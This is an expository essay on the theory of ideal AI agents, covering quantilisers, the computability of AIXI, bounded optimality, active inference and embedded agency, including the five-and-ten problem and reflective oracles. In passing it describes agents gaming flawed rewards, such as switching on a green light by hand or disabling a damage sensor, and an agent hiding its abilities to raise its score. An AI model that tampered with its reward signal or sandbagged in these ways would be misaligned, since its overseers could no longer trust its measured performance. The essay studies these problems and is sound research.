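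*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, suggests getting these probabilities from the agent's model of a human operator. A candidate function gains weight if it is simple, and if few other policies would score as well on it as the operator's own policy. Suppose the operator tests first and follows the reading. Of our seven policies (the original six, plus cutting the wire), one scores at least that well on the machine's value, and two do on the lamp's. Watching the operator leave the wire alone therefore doubles the odds that the operator cares about the machine rather than the lamp. As the world model improves, the agent should learn more about the operator's values, so better prediction would help here instead of causing a crisis.

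The proposal relies on finding the operator inside a learned model, which it leaves as an unsolved problem. It also warns that the model's concepts may differ from ours, in which case a preference for simple functions could favour strange ones.

The agent's choice also depends on how each utility function is scaled. Multiplying a utility function by 20 doesn't change the choices of an agent that has only that function. But if p is 1/3 and we multiply the lamp function by 20, testing first is worth 5.94 and cutting the wire is worth 6, so the agent cuts the wire. The probabilities don't determine how to compare the two scales, so the designer has to choose. The right function must also be among the candidates, since an agent that is unsure only about which lamp matters will still cut a wire.

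### Sampling instead of maximising

A designer who can't fix the values can weaken the planner in a controlled way. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed doing this with an agent called a quantiliser. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what people tend to do, ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top part (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A 0.1-quantiliser picks from the top 10%.

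Suppose that 60% of mechanics test first and follow the reading, 39% repair for A at once and 1% cut the wire. A quantiliser that ranks these plans by the lamp gets the following results:

| Picks from | Chance of cutting the wire | True value |
|---|---|---|
| All plans (imitation) | 1% | 0.72 |
| Top 50% | 2% | 0.79 |
| Top 10% | 10% | 0.73 |
| Top 1% | 100% | 0 |

A quantiliser that picks from the top share q of plans chooses any plan at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so it can multiply the average hidden cost by at most 1/q. The mechanics who cut the wire score 0.9 for work worth nothing, which makes the average hidden cost 0.009 under the base distribution. The 0.1-quantiliser raises this to 0.09, exactly the limit. In the three-answer example, picking from the top half gives an average quality of 0.88, which is better than best-of-n sampling achieves with any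 n.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee depends on the kind of error in the score. Quantilisers have the best worst-case performance if the score may greatly overrate plans but can underrate them only by a limited amount. If it can also underrate them without limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. People may take low-scoring actions for good reasons that the score omits, and a quantiliser discards those actions.

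Carey also tested quantilisers on a driving task, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a flawed reward. In all three, they beat agents trained to maximise that reward. They clearly beat imitation with the robot, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied in theory. The quantilisers were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the definition, and the results are weak evidence about exact quantilisers.

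MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor of 1/q can compound with each choice. If a disaster takes five actions in a row, each with a 1% chance under the base distribution, a person would cause it by accident once in 10 billion attempts. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each step could cause it once in 100,000. Choosing one policy for the whole task avoids this, but requires a base distribution over whole policies.

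*Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from, and warns that lowering q may seem to improve the results until they suddenly fail. In our table, the lamp's score rises each time q is lowered, from 0.73 for imitation to 0.9 for the top 1%, so an owner who watched only the lamp would keep lowering it. *Embedded Agency* also objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to make its successors quantilisers. MIRI answers that people rarely hand their decisions to a maximiser, so a quantiliser based on human behaviour would rarely do so either. That protection weakens if it becomes common for people to delegate decisions to such systems.

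## Specifying an ideal under limited computation

A quantiliser is designed not to maximise fully. Real planners can't maximise exactly even when designed to, because exact planning takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps, and no program can compute Solomonoff's mixture. An ideal that no machine can reach may still be a useful guide if machines can get closer and closer to it, so it matters how well they can approximate each ideal.

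### Degrees of uncomputability

A number is computable if some program can calculate it to any accuracy we ask for and then stop. A program can sometimes approach a value that it can't compute. For example, no method can always stop with the correct answer to whether a given program will ever halt. But we can run the program, answer "no" while it is running, and switch to "yes" if it halts. The answer changes at most once and is right in the end, although we never know whether a "no" is final.

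A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, even if nothing signals that they have settled. It is lower semicomputable if the estimates approach the value only from below. An ordinary computer can't approximate anything beyond the limit-computable level. It would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any program halts, and higher levels need stronger oracles. (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* opens its chapter on computability with a joke from Hutter: "I simply keep a few spare halting oracles around.")

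Leike and Hutter argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. They apply the same test to prediction in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). The symbols below are the standard names for the levels.

| Ideal | Level | What computing it would take |
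|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal agent that knows its environment | Δ⁰₁ | A program that finishes |
| Solomonoff's probability for a sequence | Σ⁰₁ | Estimates that only rise |
| Solomonoff's prediction of what comes next | Δ⁰₂ | Estimates that rise and fall but settle |
| Near-optimal AIXI | Δ⁰₂ | Estimates that rise and fall but settle |
| AIXI | Δ⁰₃ | Estimates that settle, made with a halting oracle |

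"Near-optimal" means losing less than some fixed amount ε of value after any history. The first row also assumes that the environment never stops producing observations.

We can estimate Solomonoff's probability for a sequence by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−ℓ whenever a program of ℓ bits prints the sequence, so the estimate never falls. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, so its estimate can move in either direction. If the ratio goes from 0.2/0.4 to 0.2/0.5 and then to 0.3/0.5, the estimated prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and then rises to 0.6. If we remove the programs that eventually stop producing output, the remaining mixture isn't even limit computable for some programming languages.

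Exact AIXI is harder to compute than near-optimal AIXI because of ties. Suppose a late repair is worth exactly two thirds of an early one, so that testing first and repairing at once are both worth 0.6. A program that always recommends the action with the higher estimate might keep switching its recommendation forever as the estimates overtake each other. A near-optimal agent can avoid this by keeping its current choice unless another action's estimate is higher by more than, say, 0.01. Once the estimates have nearly settled, it can switch only a limited number of times. Leike and Hutter add that the permitted loss can shrink to zero over time, so a near-optimal agent gives up little value.

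The infinite future caused a second difficulty. An older definition of AIXI counted only the rewards in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and then rewards of 0 forever. The older agent values the first action at 0 and takes the second. Counting all rewards received corrects this mistake and lowers the agent by one level in the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and Hutter state that AIXI is not limit computable, but this result applies to the older definition. They prove that exact AIXI under the newer definition is no higher than Δ⁰₃ and that no program computes it, which leaves open whether it is limit computable.

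Extra exploration does not necessarily make an agent less computable. Leike and Hutter show that knowledge-seeking agents with finite horizons have limit-computable near-optimal versions, and they construct a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal.

Limit computability is still a weak guarantee, because it puts no bound on how long a program takes to converge. A program approximating AIXI might recommend the wrong repair for a million years before settling on the right one, and nobody could tell when it had settled.

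### Why no program can be AIXI

No program can compute Solomonoff's predictions. If one could, a second program could run it and always print the bit with the lower predicted probability, or either bit if they were equally likely. Each printed bit would then have a predicted probability of at most 1/2, so the first t bits together would have a probability of at most 2^−t. But the second program is itself one of the hypotheses in the mixture. If its weight is 2^−100, the mixture must always give its output a probability of at least 2^−100. The first 101 bits would therefore need a probability of both at most 2^−101 and at least 2^−100, which is impossible.

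Leike and Hutter use a similar argument for AIXI. If AIXI were computable, some environment could run a copy of it, give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent acted as AIXI would, and give 1 forever after its first departure. Suppose this environment started with a weight of 1/1,000. Its predictions are always right, so its weight never falls, and departing is always worth at least 0.001. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so it would eventually expect less than 0.001 from continuing, and would depart. This is a contradiction, because AIXI cannot depart from what AIXI would do, so AIXI is not computable.

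### Is there a best computable agent?

Dovetail's comparison with the rational numbers below pi suggests there may be no best computable agent. This is correct if we judge agents by their expected discounted reward under the universal prior, and we can prove it using only two facts from Leike and Hutter.

No computable policy does as well as AIXI, but computable policies can come as close as we like. If two policies agree for the first k steps, their values differ by at most the share of the total discount weight that lies after step k. With a discount of 0.9, that share is 0.9ᵏ, which is below 1% after 44 steps. A program could therefore store AIXI's actions for the first 44 steps in a table, do anything afterwards, and fall short of AIXI's value by less than 1% of the highest possible reward.

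Every computable agent falls short of AIXI by some amount d. A table that copies AIXI for k steps does better than that agent if k is large enough that the later steps carry less than d of the weight. So no computable agent is best.

The argument requires bounded rewards, discounting and an infinite lifetime. If the lifetime is fixed, a finite table can reproduce the ideal policy for all of it, so a best computable agent exists. The three-row table for the repair problem is an example. No single program can produce AIXI's table for every lifetime, but each table exists. The argument also fails in any class of environments where some computable policy is optimal.

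Nobody could build these successively better tables. Even with only two possible percepts at each step, a table for 44 steps has about 18 trillion rows. Adding seven steps would halve the possible shortfall but multiply the number of rows by 128. Nobody could be sure that the rows were filled in correctly, either.

These near-ideal agents are lookup tables, which is more awkward for a specification by parts. Requiring computability therefore doesn't pick out one ideal or favour agents built from a value representation, a world model and a planner.

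Limiting the program's length solves the first problem. There are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs of at most ℓ bits, so at least one has the highest score. The limit also excludes long tables, and Altair proposed a length limit for this reason when looking for agents. A penalty for length would also work. If utility lies between 0 and 1 and each bit lowers the score by 0.001, no program longer than 1,000 bits can beat the empty program, so only finitely many candidates remain.

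The specification also needs a limit on running time, because a short program may take centuries to choose an action. A time limit alone may not be enough, because on a machine that could jump to any row of a table in one step, a lookup table of any length would meet the limit.

### AIXItl

Hutter's own solution is an agent called AIXItl. It limits the length of candidate policy programs and their computation time in each cycle (Sunehag, 2026, *From Grind to Grasp*).

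In Hutter's construction, each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl considers only programs whose estimates it has proved are never too high. In each cycle, it runs all of them and takes the action with the highest estimate. In the repair problem, a program that repairs for A at once and outputs an estimate of 1 would have no such proof, but one that tests first and outputs 0.81 could. The proof requirement protects the agent from the optimiser's curse, since a plan can no longer be chosen because its reward was overestimated.

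This protection also excludes good programs that have no short enough proof, and Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXItl's convergence depends on the strength of the proof system. Even with a limit of 100 bits, there are more than 10³⁰ possible programs, and AIXItl may have to run each of them in every cycle. It therefore uses far more computation than it allows each candidate.

### Idealising the whole program

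Russell and Subramanian's standard of bounded optimality is the best program that a given machine can run. It avoids this difficulty by applying the computational limit to the agent itself. Time spent thinking lowers the agent's score through its effects on the world.

Calculative rationality, by contrast, requires an agent only to eventually return the choice that was right when it began to deliberate. The earlier chess program that loses on time would meet this standard, even if it took 10⁵⁰ times too long. The repair problem shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose our agent runs on a machine so slow that planning takes up the whole first step.

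| Program | What it does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Three-row table | Tests, then follows the reading | 0.81 |
| Fixed rule | Repairs for A at once | 0.6 |
| Planner that allows for its delay | Plans, then repairs for A at the second step | 0.54 |
| Planner that ignores its delay | Plans, then runs the test with no time left for a repair | 0 |

Both planners do worse than a fixed rule, even though they have the right values, an accurate model of the machine and an exact search procedure. The bounded-optimal program is the table, or the fixed rule if the machine has no room for three rows.

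Even if we know what would make each part of an agent ideal, the best program for a real machine may not contain approximations of those parts. This is a serious challenge to specifying an agent by its parts. Russell and Subramanian suspect, but say they have not proven, that designs made for calculative rationality may be poor starting points for bounded optimality.

A designer might instead add a part that decides how long to think. Russell and Subramanian object that this decision also takes time, and is often harder than the original decision. Their standard avoids this regress because it scores the program as a whole, including any time spent deciding whether to think.

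The weakness of bounded optimality is that it gives little help in finding the optimal program. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and nobody knows which would score best in tournament chess.

Russell and Subramanian solve some simpler cases, using an automatic mail sorter as their example. The designer has a stock of decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If the result loses a fixed amount of value each second, the best program runs the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss over its running time. These results assume that someone has already written and measured the procedures.

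The ideal also depends on the machine. Asymptotic bounded optimality is a weaker standard that reduces this dependence. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well on hard enough problems as the best program does on the original machine.

### Counting deliberation as work

Sunehag objects that AIXI leaves out the computation an agent can save by reusing earlier results. His work-bounded agents have a limited budget that covers reading observations, choosing what to compute, updating beliefs, and storing or using results. An agent can keep programs, data and unfinished calculations for later.

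Suppose our slow planner has to repair a series of machines and can store its plan. It gets 0.54 for the first machine, because planning uses up a step, and 0.81 for each one after that. Over two machines it averages 0.675, compared with 0.6 for the fixed rule. Planning is therefore worse than the fixed rule for a single machine but better for two or more.

When computation is limited, the quality of a world model also depends on how much work its predictions take. In one of Sunehag's examples, a row of cells each contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell is replaced by the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. Finding the value of one cell after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But whenever the number of steps is a power of two, the answer is the sum of the cell's own starting value and that of the cell that many places to its right. Both methods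 make the same predictions, so they are equally accurate by any measure, but an agent with little time should use the second.

Comparisons of work must also hold outside help constant. Someone searching for a 20-bit code may need 1,048,576 attempts, but only 1,024 if they already know the first ten bits. Sunehag therefore limits the length of any extra input and asks what a system can achieve within each work budget. He calls this its grasp of the task.

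This standard doesn't always identify a single best system, because one system may do better with a small computing budget and another with a large one. The result also depends on which operations count toward the budget and what counts as part of the system. The standard is more useful for comparing agents than for defining a single ideal one.

### Active inference

The approaches so far keep expected utility as the goal and limit the program that pursues it, whereas active inference changes the ideal. Levine presents it as a second view of agency, in which an agent predicts what it wants to observe and acts to make the prediction true. For example, a creature that strongly predicts a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

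The agent's beliefs must belong to some manageable family. Exact Bayesian updating requires a sum over every possible state, which may be far too many. The agent instead chooses the belief q in its family with the lowest variational free energy:

F(q, x) = Σ q(z) · log₂[q(z) / (p(x | z) · q̄(z))]

Here q̄ is the belief before the observation x, as in the earlier update rule. This score equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the exact Bayesian belief, plus the surprise of x. The surprise is the same for every q, so the belief with the lowest score is the one closest to the exact belief. With a suitable family, the agent can find this belief without computing the full sum. If the family contains every possible belief, the result is ordinary Bayesian updating.

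A badly chosen family of beliefs can make the agent overconfident. Suppose that fault A is a broken pump, fault B is a broken valve, and exactly one of them has occurred. The agent's family contains only beliefs that treat the pump and the valve as independent. Almost all of these give some probability to both being broken or neither, which the exact belief rules out, so their divergence from it is infinite. The only two with finite divergence are certainty that only the pump is broken and certainty that only the valve is. The first is closer to the exact belief, which gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. The agent therefore becomes certain of fault A, sees no point in testing, and repairs for A immediately.

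The agent's goals take the form of a probability distribution g over observations. We can translate between g and a utility function by using

u = Σ log₂ g(xₜ)

where the sum runs over the steps. Adding a constant to u makes no difference. For the outcomes of the repair problem, the translation looks like this:

| What the agent sees at the end | Utility | Probability under g | log₂ g |
|---|---|---|---|
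| Machine repaired early | 1 | 0.41 | −1.28 |
| Machine repaired late | 0.9 | 0.38 | −1.38 |
| Machine still broken | 0 | 0.21 | −2.28 |

The last column is the utility minus 2.28. This translation covers only utilities that depend on observations, so an agent with this kind of goal has the same weakness as one that values a green light rather than a working machine.

To choose a policy, the agent minimises its expected free energy:

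Σ [average of −log₂ g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ)

Minimising the first sum alone would be the same as maximising expected utility. In the second sum, I(zₜ; xₜ) is the information that the agent expects each observation to give about the hidden state. This term substitutes for planning ahead and takes less computation.

The substitute sometimes works. Suppose that repairs are possible only at the second step. A planner that looks one step ahead rates testing and waiting equally at the first step, since neither repairs anything. The test gives 0.51 bits of information about the fault, so an agent that values information will run it and then get 0.81 instead of 0.54.

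In the original problem, the same agent makes the wrong choice. Looking one step ahead, it gives testing a score of 0.51. It gives repairing for A a score of 1.57, made up of 0.6 for the chance of success and 0.97 for information, because the result will reveal the fault for certain. So the agent repairs at once and uses up its only attempt before it learns the fault.

The scale of the utilities also matters in active inference. Doubling every utility makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected utility, but it makes an active-inference agent give its goals twice as much weight relative to information. A designer therefore has to choose this relative weight.

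### The cost of separate parts

An agent with a separate planner has to search for a good action each time it acts, while a learned policy can go straight from observation to action. Training the policy may take a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over all the actions the agent takes in its life. The policy can also leave out features of the world that don't affect its reward and use patterns that recur in its task.

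Specifying an agent by separate parts lets a designer change one and keep the others. A planner can use the same world model to pursue a new goal immediately, whereas a policy trained for one goal may do very badly at another.

Suppose planning no longer delays the repair but lowers the planner's score by 0.05 per machine. With the usual values, the planner gets 0.76 and the three-row table gets 0.81. Then the owner decides that a late repair is worth only 0.5. The planner switches to repairing at once and gets 0.55, while the table keeps testing and gets 0.45. The table therefore scores 0.05 more than the planner per machine before the change and 0.10 less after it, so it is the better choice only if more than two thirds of the machines arrive before the change.

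This argument about computation is sometimes relevant to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. It suggests that an agent able to take on any goal at short notice will need a lot of computation, and that designers will often settle for something more specialised. It doesn't show that the combinations the thesis describes are impossible.

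Designers can also combine the two approaches by using a planner to train a policy. Sunehag gives the example of a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) trained on the values that a chess engine's search assigned to moves. The transformer plays strongly without doing any search itself. If the rules of chess changed, though, designers would have to rerun the search under the new rules and retrain the network.

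## When the agent is part of the world it models

Every agent so far has interacted with its environment only through actions and observations. A boundary separates its memory, values and calculations from everything it wants to change. Even the slow planner, which used up a step by thinking, affected the workshop only through what it did and when.

A real agent is a physical part of the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who acts in the real world. Alexei sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. They call agents like Alexei, including AIXI, "dualistic" and agents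 like Emmy "embedded".

All three parts of the specification relied on the boundary between the agent and the world. The utility function could leave out what happened inside the agent. The transition rule T gave the planner a next state for every action, including actions the agent would never take. The world model could be as large as necessary because it took up no room in the world it described.

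### Values about the agent itself

As Dovetail notes, an agent that values its own inner states, such as freedom from pain, needs a world model that includes them.

Suppose the repair agent runs on a battery, the test drains it, and the agent values ending with a charged battery at 0.3. Repairing at once is then worth 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and testing first is still worth 0.81. An agent whose model left out the battery would value repairing at once at only 0.6, so it would choose the worse option and test first.

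*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* handles such cases while keeping the boundary between the agent and its environment. It adds internal states to the usual model, along with a rule for how each observation changes them, so that the utility function can refer to these states. This works if the agent's internal states change only in response to what it observes, but not if a mechanic can unplug the agent's memory or the agent can rewrite it.

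If an agent can rewrite its own states, it is also less clear what it should count as success. Suppose it has a damage sensor that it can switch off. Doing so gives the agent everything it wants if it values the absence of the signal, but gains it nothing if it values being undamaged. When the agent switched on the green light by hand, we could call it cheating, because the owner wanted a working machine. But someone who takes a painkiller isn't cheating, because they wanted to be rid of the pain itself. The designer has to decide whether the agent's inner states are more like the green light or the pain.

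An agent might also value following a certain rule, such as answering questions as an expert would. If it is scored on the questions people actually ask, it can raise its score by hiding what it can do, because people tend to bring harder questions to a system that seems able to answer them. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* leaves open how to represent the effect of an agent's rule on the questions it will be asked.

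### The five-and-ten problem

A planner compares what would follow from each action. An agent that knows its own program may be able to work out which action it will take, and it is then unclear what "would follow" means for the others. If the agent uses conditional probabilities, an action with probability 0 gives

P(x | a) = P(x and a) / P(a) = 0/0.

The problem can be worse than an undefined number. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

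Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5. The argument uses Löb's theorem, under which a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
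3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this by following the same steps.
5. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove P. It finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical error. Its belief about the $10 is true only because it doesn't take the $10, and more thinking won't correct it.

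A commenter in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that a simpler version of the agent is hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement rather than for the best action. The version above searches more widely, but it still favours the $5, because finding a proof makes it take the $5 and it takes the $10 only by default. *Embedded Agency* concedes this and considers an agent that takes whichever action the first proof it finds recommends. If this agent checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But genuine proofs get longer as the universe becomes harder to predict, while spurious ones hardly do, so in a complicated enough world the agent finds a spurious proof first.

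An agent that is uncertain about its own behaviour can do the calculation, but the result may not be sensible. An agent might reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that a damaged agent would come to harm. If it always turns left for this reason, its reasoning is faulty.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same failure in agents that get their probabilities for mathematical statements from a market among traders. A trader can keep the market's estimate for some action low without losing money, because the agent never takes the action and so never tests the estimate.

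One remedy is to make the agent occasionally take every action, at moments it can't predict. An agent that takes the $10 at random one time in a hundred will learn that doing so yields $10. But taking an action at random can have different results from taking it as a policy. For example, an agent might apply to be a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a tiny chance of random theft, so stealing looks profitable whenever the agent explores it. If the agent then adopted stealing as its policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and reject it.

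### Trusting a later self

A planner also has to rely on its own future choices. Testing first is worth 0.81 only if the agent later follows the reading. Backward induction takes care of this by working out the later choices in advance, but an agent that expects to become smarter can't predict exactly what its smarter self will do. Suppose it thinks that its later self will follow the reading with probability c and otherwise do the opposite, which is worth 0.09. Testing first is better than repairing at once only if

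0.81c + 0.09(1 − c) > 0.6, that is, if c > 0.71.

The agent can't safely justify this trust by accepting that whatever it can prove is true. By Löb's theorem, if the agent can prove, for every statement P, that P is true if it is provable, then it can prove every P, including the false ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for similar reasons when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and it proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem. *Embedded Agency* warns that agents that trust their later selves without any reason can put off a task forever, because they can always do it later.

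### The grain-of-truth problem

An embedded agent's model has to describe a world that contains the agent, and therefore the model. Even a compressed model can lead to paradox. For example, if you are mapping a road that is still under construction, and the builders will look at your map and build the road somewhere else, no map you draw can be right.

Some of the guarantee survives even when the true environment isn't in the agent's class. *Embedded Agency* suggests thinking of each hypothesis as an expert whose advice the agent trusts to some degree. The agent's predictions are then nearly as good as those of any expert on its list, even if none of them is right. But the existing results about how well AIXI *acts* all assume that the true environment is on the list.

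AIXI assumes that its hypothesis class contains the true environment, but this can fail when the environment includes another agent. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute AIXI. So when two AIXI agents share a world, that world is in neither agent's hypothesis class.

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies or environments that includes the ideal agents reasoning about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of a small class that includes them. Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, using the rewards from a later paper, both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Each agent believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown step or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and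 then defect forever. The best response to this belief is to cooperate until the other seems about to defect, and then defect forever. This is one of the policies each agent considers possible, so each has a correct hypothesis about the other.

If we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response to the expanded list is no longer on it. We could add that response too, but this would change what the other agent should do, and its new policy would be missing from the first agent's list. Adding policies one at a time may never end, so the class of policies has to be complete from the start.

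### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Each question is whether a program T, given a particular input, outputs 1 with probability greater than some number p. The oracle must answer "yes" if it does and "no" if T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. If T outputs 1 with probability exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

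The last rule prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no", so either definite answer is false. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule allows a random answer in that case.

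An agent can also use the oracle to plan. To compare testing first with repairing immediately, it writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.81 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.605, and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2. The oracle returns "yes", so the agent runs the test. If two actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and either answer is acceptable, which avoids the problem with ties that made exact AIXI so hard to compute.

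The planner is now another program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class it reasons about. Leike and colleagues prove that their class contains every computable policy, as well as ideal Bayesian policies for a wide range of priors. They also construct a reflective oracle that is limit computable.

A Bayesian agent in an unknown environment may explore too little even if one of its hypotheses is correct, as AIXI can. Agents that use Thompson sampling converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small ε by changing only its own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also gives limit-computable strategies that converge to such an equilibrium in any computable game, even when the players don't know the game.

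Reflective oracles solve the problem of self-reference, but *Embedded Agency* objects that agents with these oracles still have unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. Emmy, the paper's example of an embedded agent, is smaller than the world she models, so neither is true of her. She could know the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe and still be unsure of almost everything that follows from them.

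### Agents that predict their own actions

In the work just described, an agent can model other agents but still treats its own policy as separate from the world. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a "universe", a program λ that produces the whole record, including the agent's own actions. The agent combines these hypotheses in a mixture ρ and updates their weights twice per step, after its action a and again after the observation x:

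w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | h, a, x) = w(λ | h, a) · λ(x | h, a) / ρ(x | h, a)

It then plans with ρ(x | h, a), so it treats the action it is considering as evidence.

Suppose this agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and assigns probability q to the other player making the same choice. Cooperating is worth 2q, and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. The agent cooperates if q is above 3/4, so it cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

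A preference for short programs encourages such beliefs. If two unrelated agents each take 100 bits to describe, describing a universe that contains both takes about 200. If one agent is a copy of the other, describing the universe might take only 110 bits, which gives it 2⁹⁰ times as much weight as the universe with unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior always links what an agent believes about itself to what it believes about its environment, whichever programming language defines the prior.

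Their main result on mutual prediction extends the convergence guarantee for Bayesian mixtures to predictions of the agent's own future actions and those of other agents, even while all of them are learning. The mixture must give positive weight to the true universe, with the agent in it. They then use reflective oracles to construct a class in which this condition holds for universes containing these agents. The agents eventually come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what happens.

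Beliefs about what *doesn't* happen can stay wrong, so the five-and-ten problem returns in a new form. To avoid dividing by zero, Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible history some probability. Suppose its beliefs are as follows:

| Universe | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent takes $5 and gets $5 | 0.98 |
| The agent takes $10 and gets nothing | 0.015 |
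| The agent takes $10 and gets $10 | 0.005 |

Given that it takes the $10, the agent expects 10 × 0.005/0.02 = $2.50. It therefore takes the $5, as it expected to. This is the wrong choice, even though the true universe is on its list. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy the agent's best response. They suggest that embedded agents may be even more prone to this than AIXI, because merely departing from a policy can count as evidence of being in a bad universe.

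The convergence results also need strong assumptions. The agents are uncomputable, and they all have to consult the same oracle, whose answers are already consistent. They therefore predict one another by relying on a shared source of answers rather than by working each other out independently. The paper also introduces an oracle that is closer to Solomonoff's method, but it requires all the agents to have the same prior and lets them plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation, such as a neural network, to violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they don't know how much of the benefit would remain.

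### An agent computed inside its environment

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the environment instead. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any computer program, so it can run an agent, which is then a pattern in a finite region of the grid.

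Suppose the agent's internal state fills a block of 10 by 10 cells. The block's next state depends only on the current states of its own cells and the 44 cells around it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the cells that can influence the agent's internal state are exactly its inputs, the agent faces an ordinary environment with hidden states, observations and actions. This is essentially Levine's interaction loop, except that the environment has infinitely many states. Under that condition, we can derive the boundary that we assumed at the beginning.

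The theorem doesn't remove the limit on size. A block of 100 cells has at most 2¹⁰⁰ states, and a bigger block is still smaller than the grid. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that an embedded agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a fixed solution. They propose an objective called interactivity, which rewards complex behaviour that the agent can still predict from its past experience. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks sustained interactivity poorly, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew.

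An agent that maximizes interactivity does worse if it stops learning, but this is partly because the designers chose an objective that rewards learning. For someone who wants a machine repaired, interactivity has the same drawback as knowledge-seeking.

### Does the division into parts survive?

The best evidence that this division into parts still works comes from the embedded theories. Meulemans and colleagues still give their agent a predictive model, a planner and a reward to maximise. They also prove that if the agent's beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about the environment, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. The earlier specification is therefore a special case of theirs, and Lewandowski and colleagues give a condition under which the boundary it draws is real. The repair problem meets both requirements, since the pump's fault doesn't depend on how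 anyone decides to fix it.

Demski and Garrabrant also defend studying ideals that nobody could build. They compare themselves to a theorist who uses an abstract model to understand something, despite a programmer's complaint that the model would never run. But they think the dualistic ideal omits more than computing limits, because an embedded agent has to solve problems that are "different in kind" from approximate Bayesian updating.

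A variant of the repair problem shows one way the division can mislead. Suppose owners can read the agent's program before choosing a workshop. If the program tests first, 60% of arriving machines have fault A, as before. If it always repairs for A without testing, most owners of machines with fault B go elsewhere, and 90% of arrivals have fault A. An agent that tests first has an accurate model and correctly calculates that repairing the present machine for A without testing would be worth 0.6. It therefore keeps testing and earns 0.81, although a program that always repaired for A would earn 0.9.

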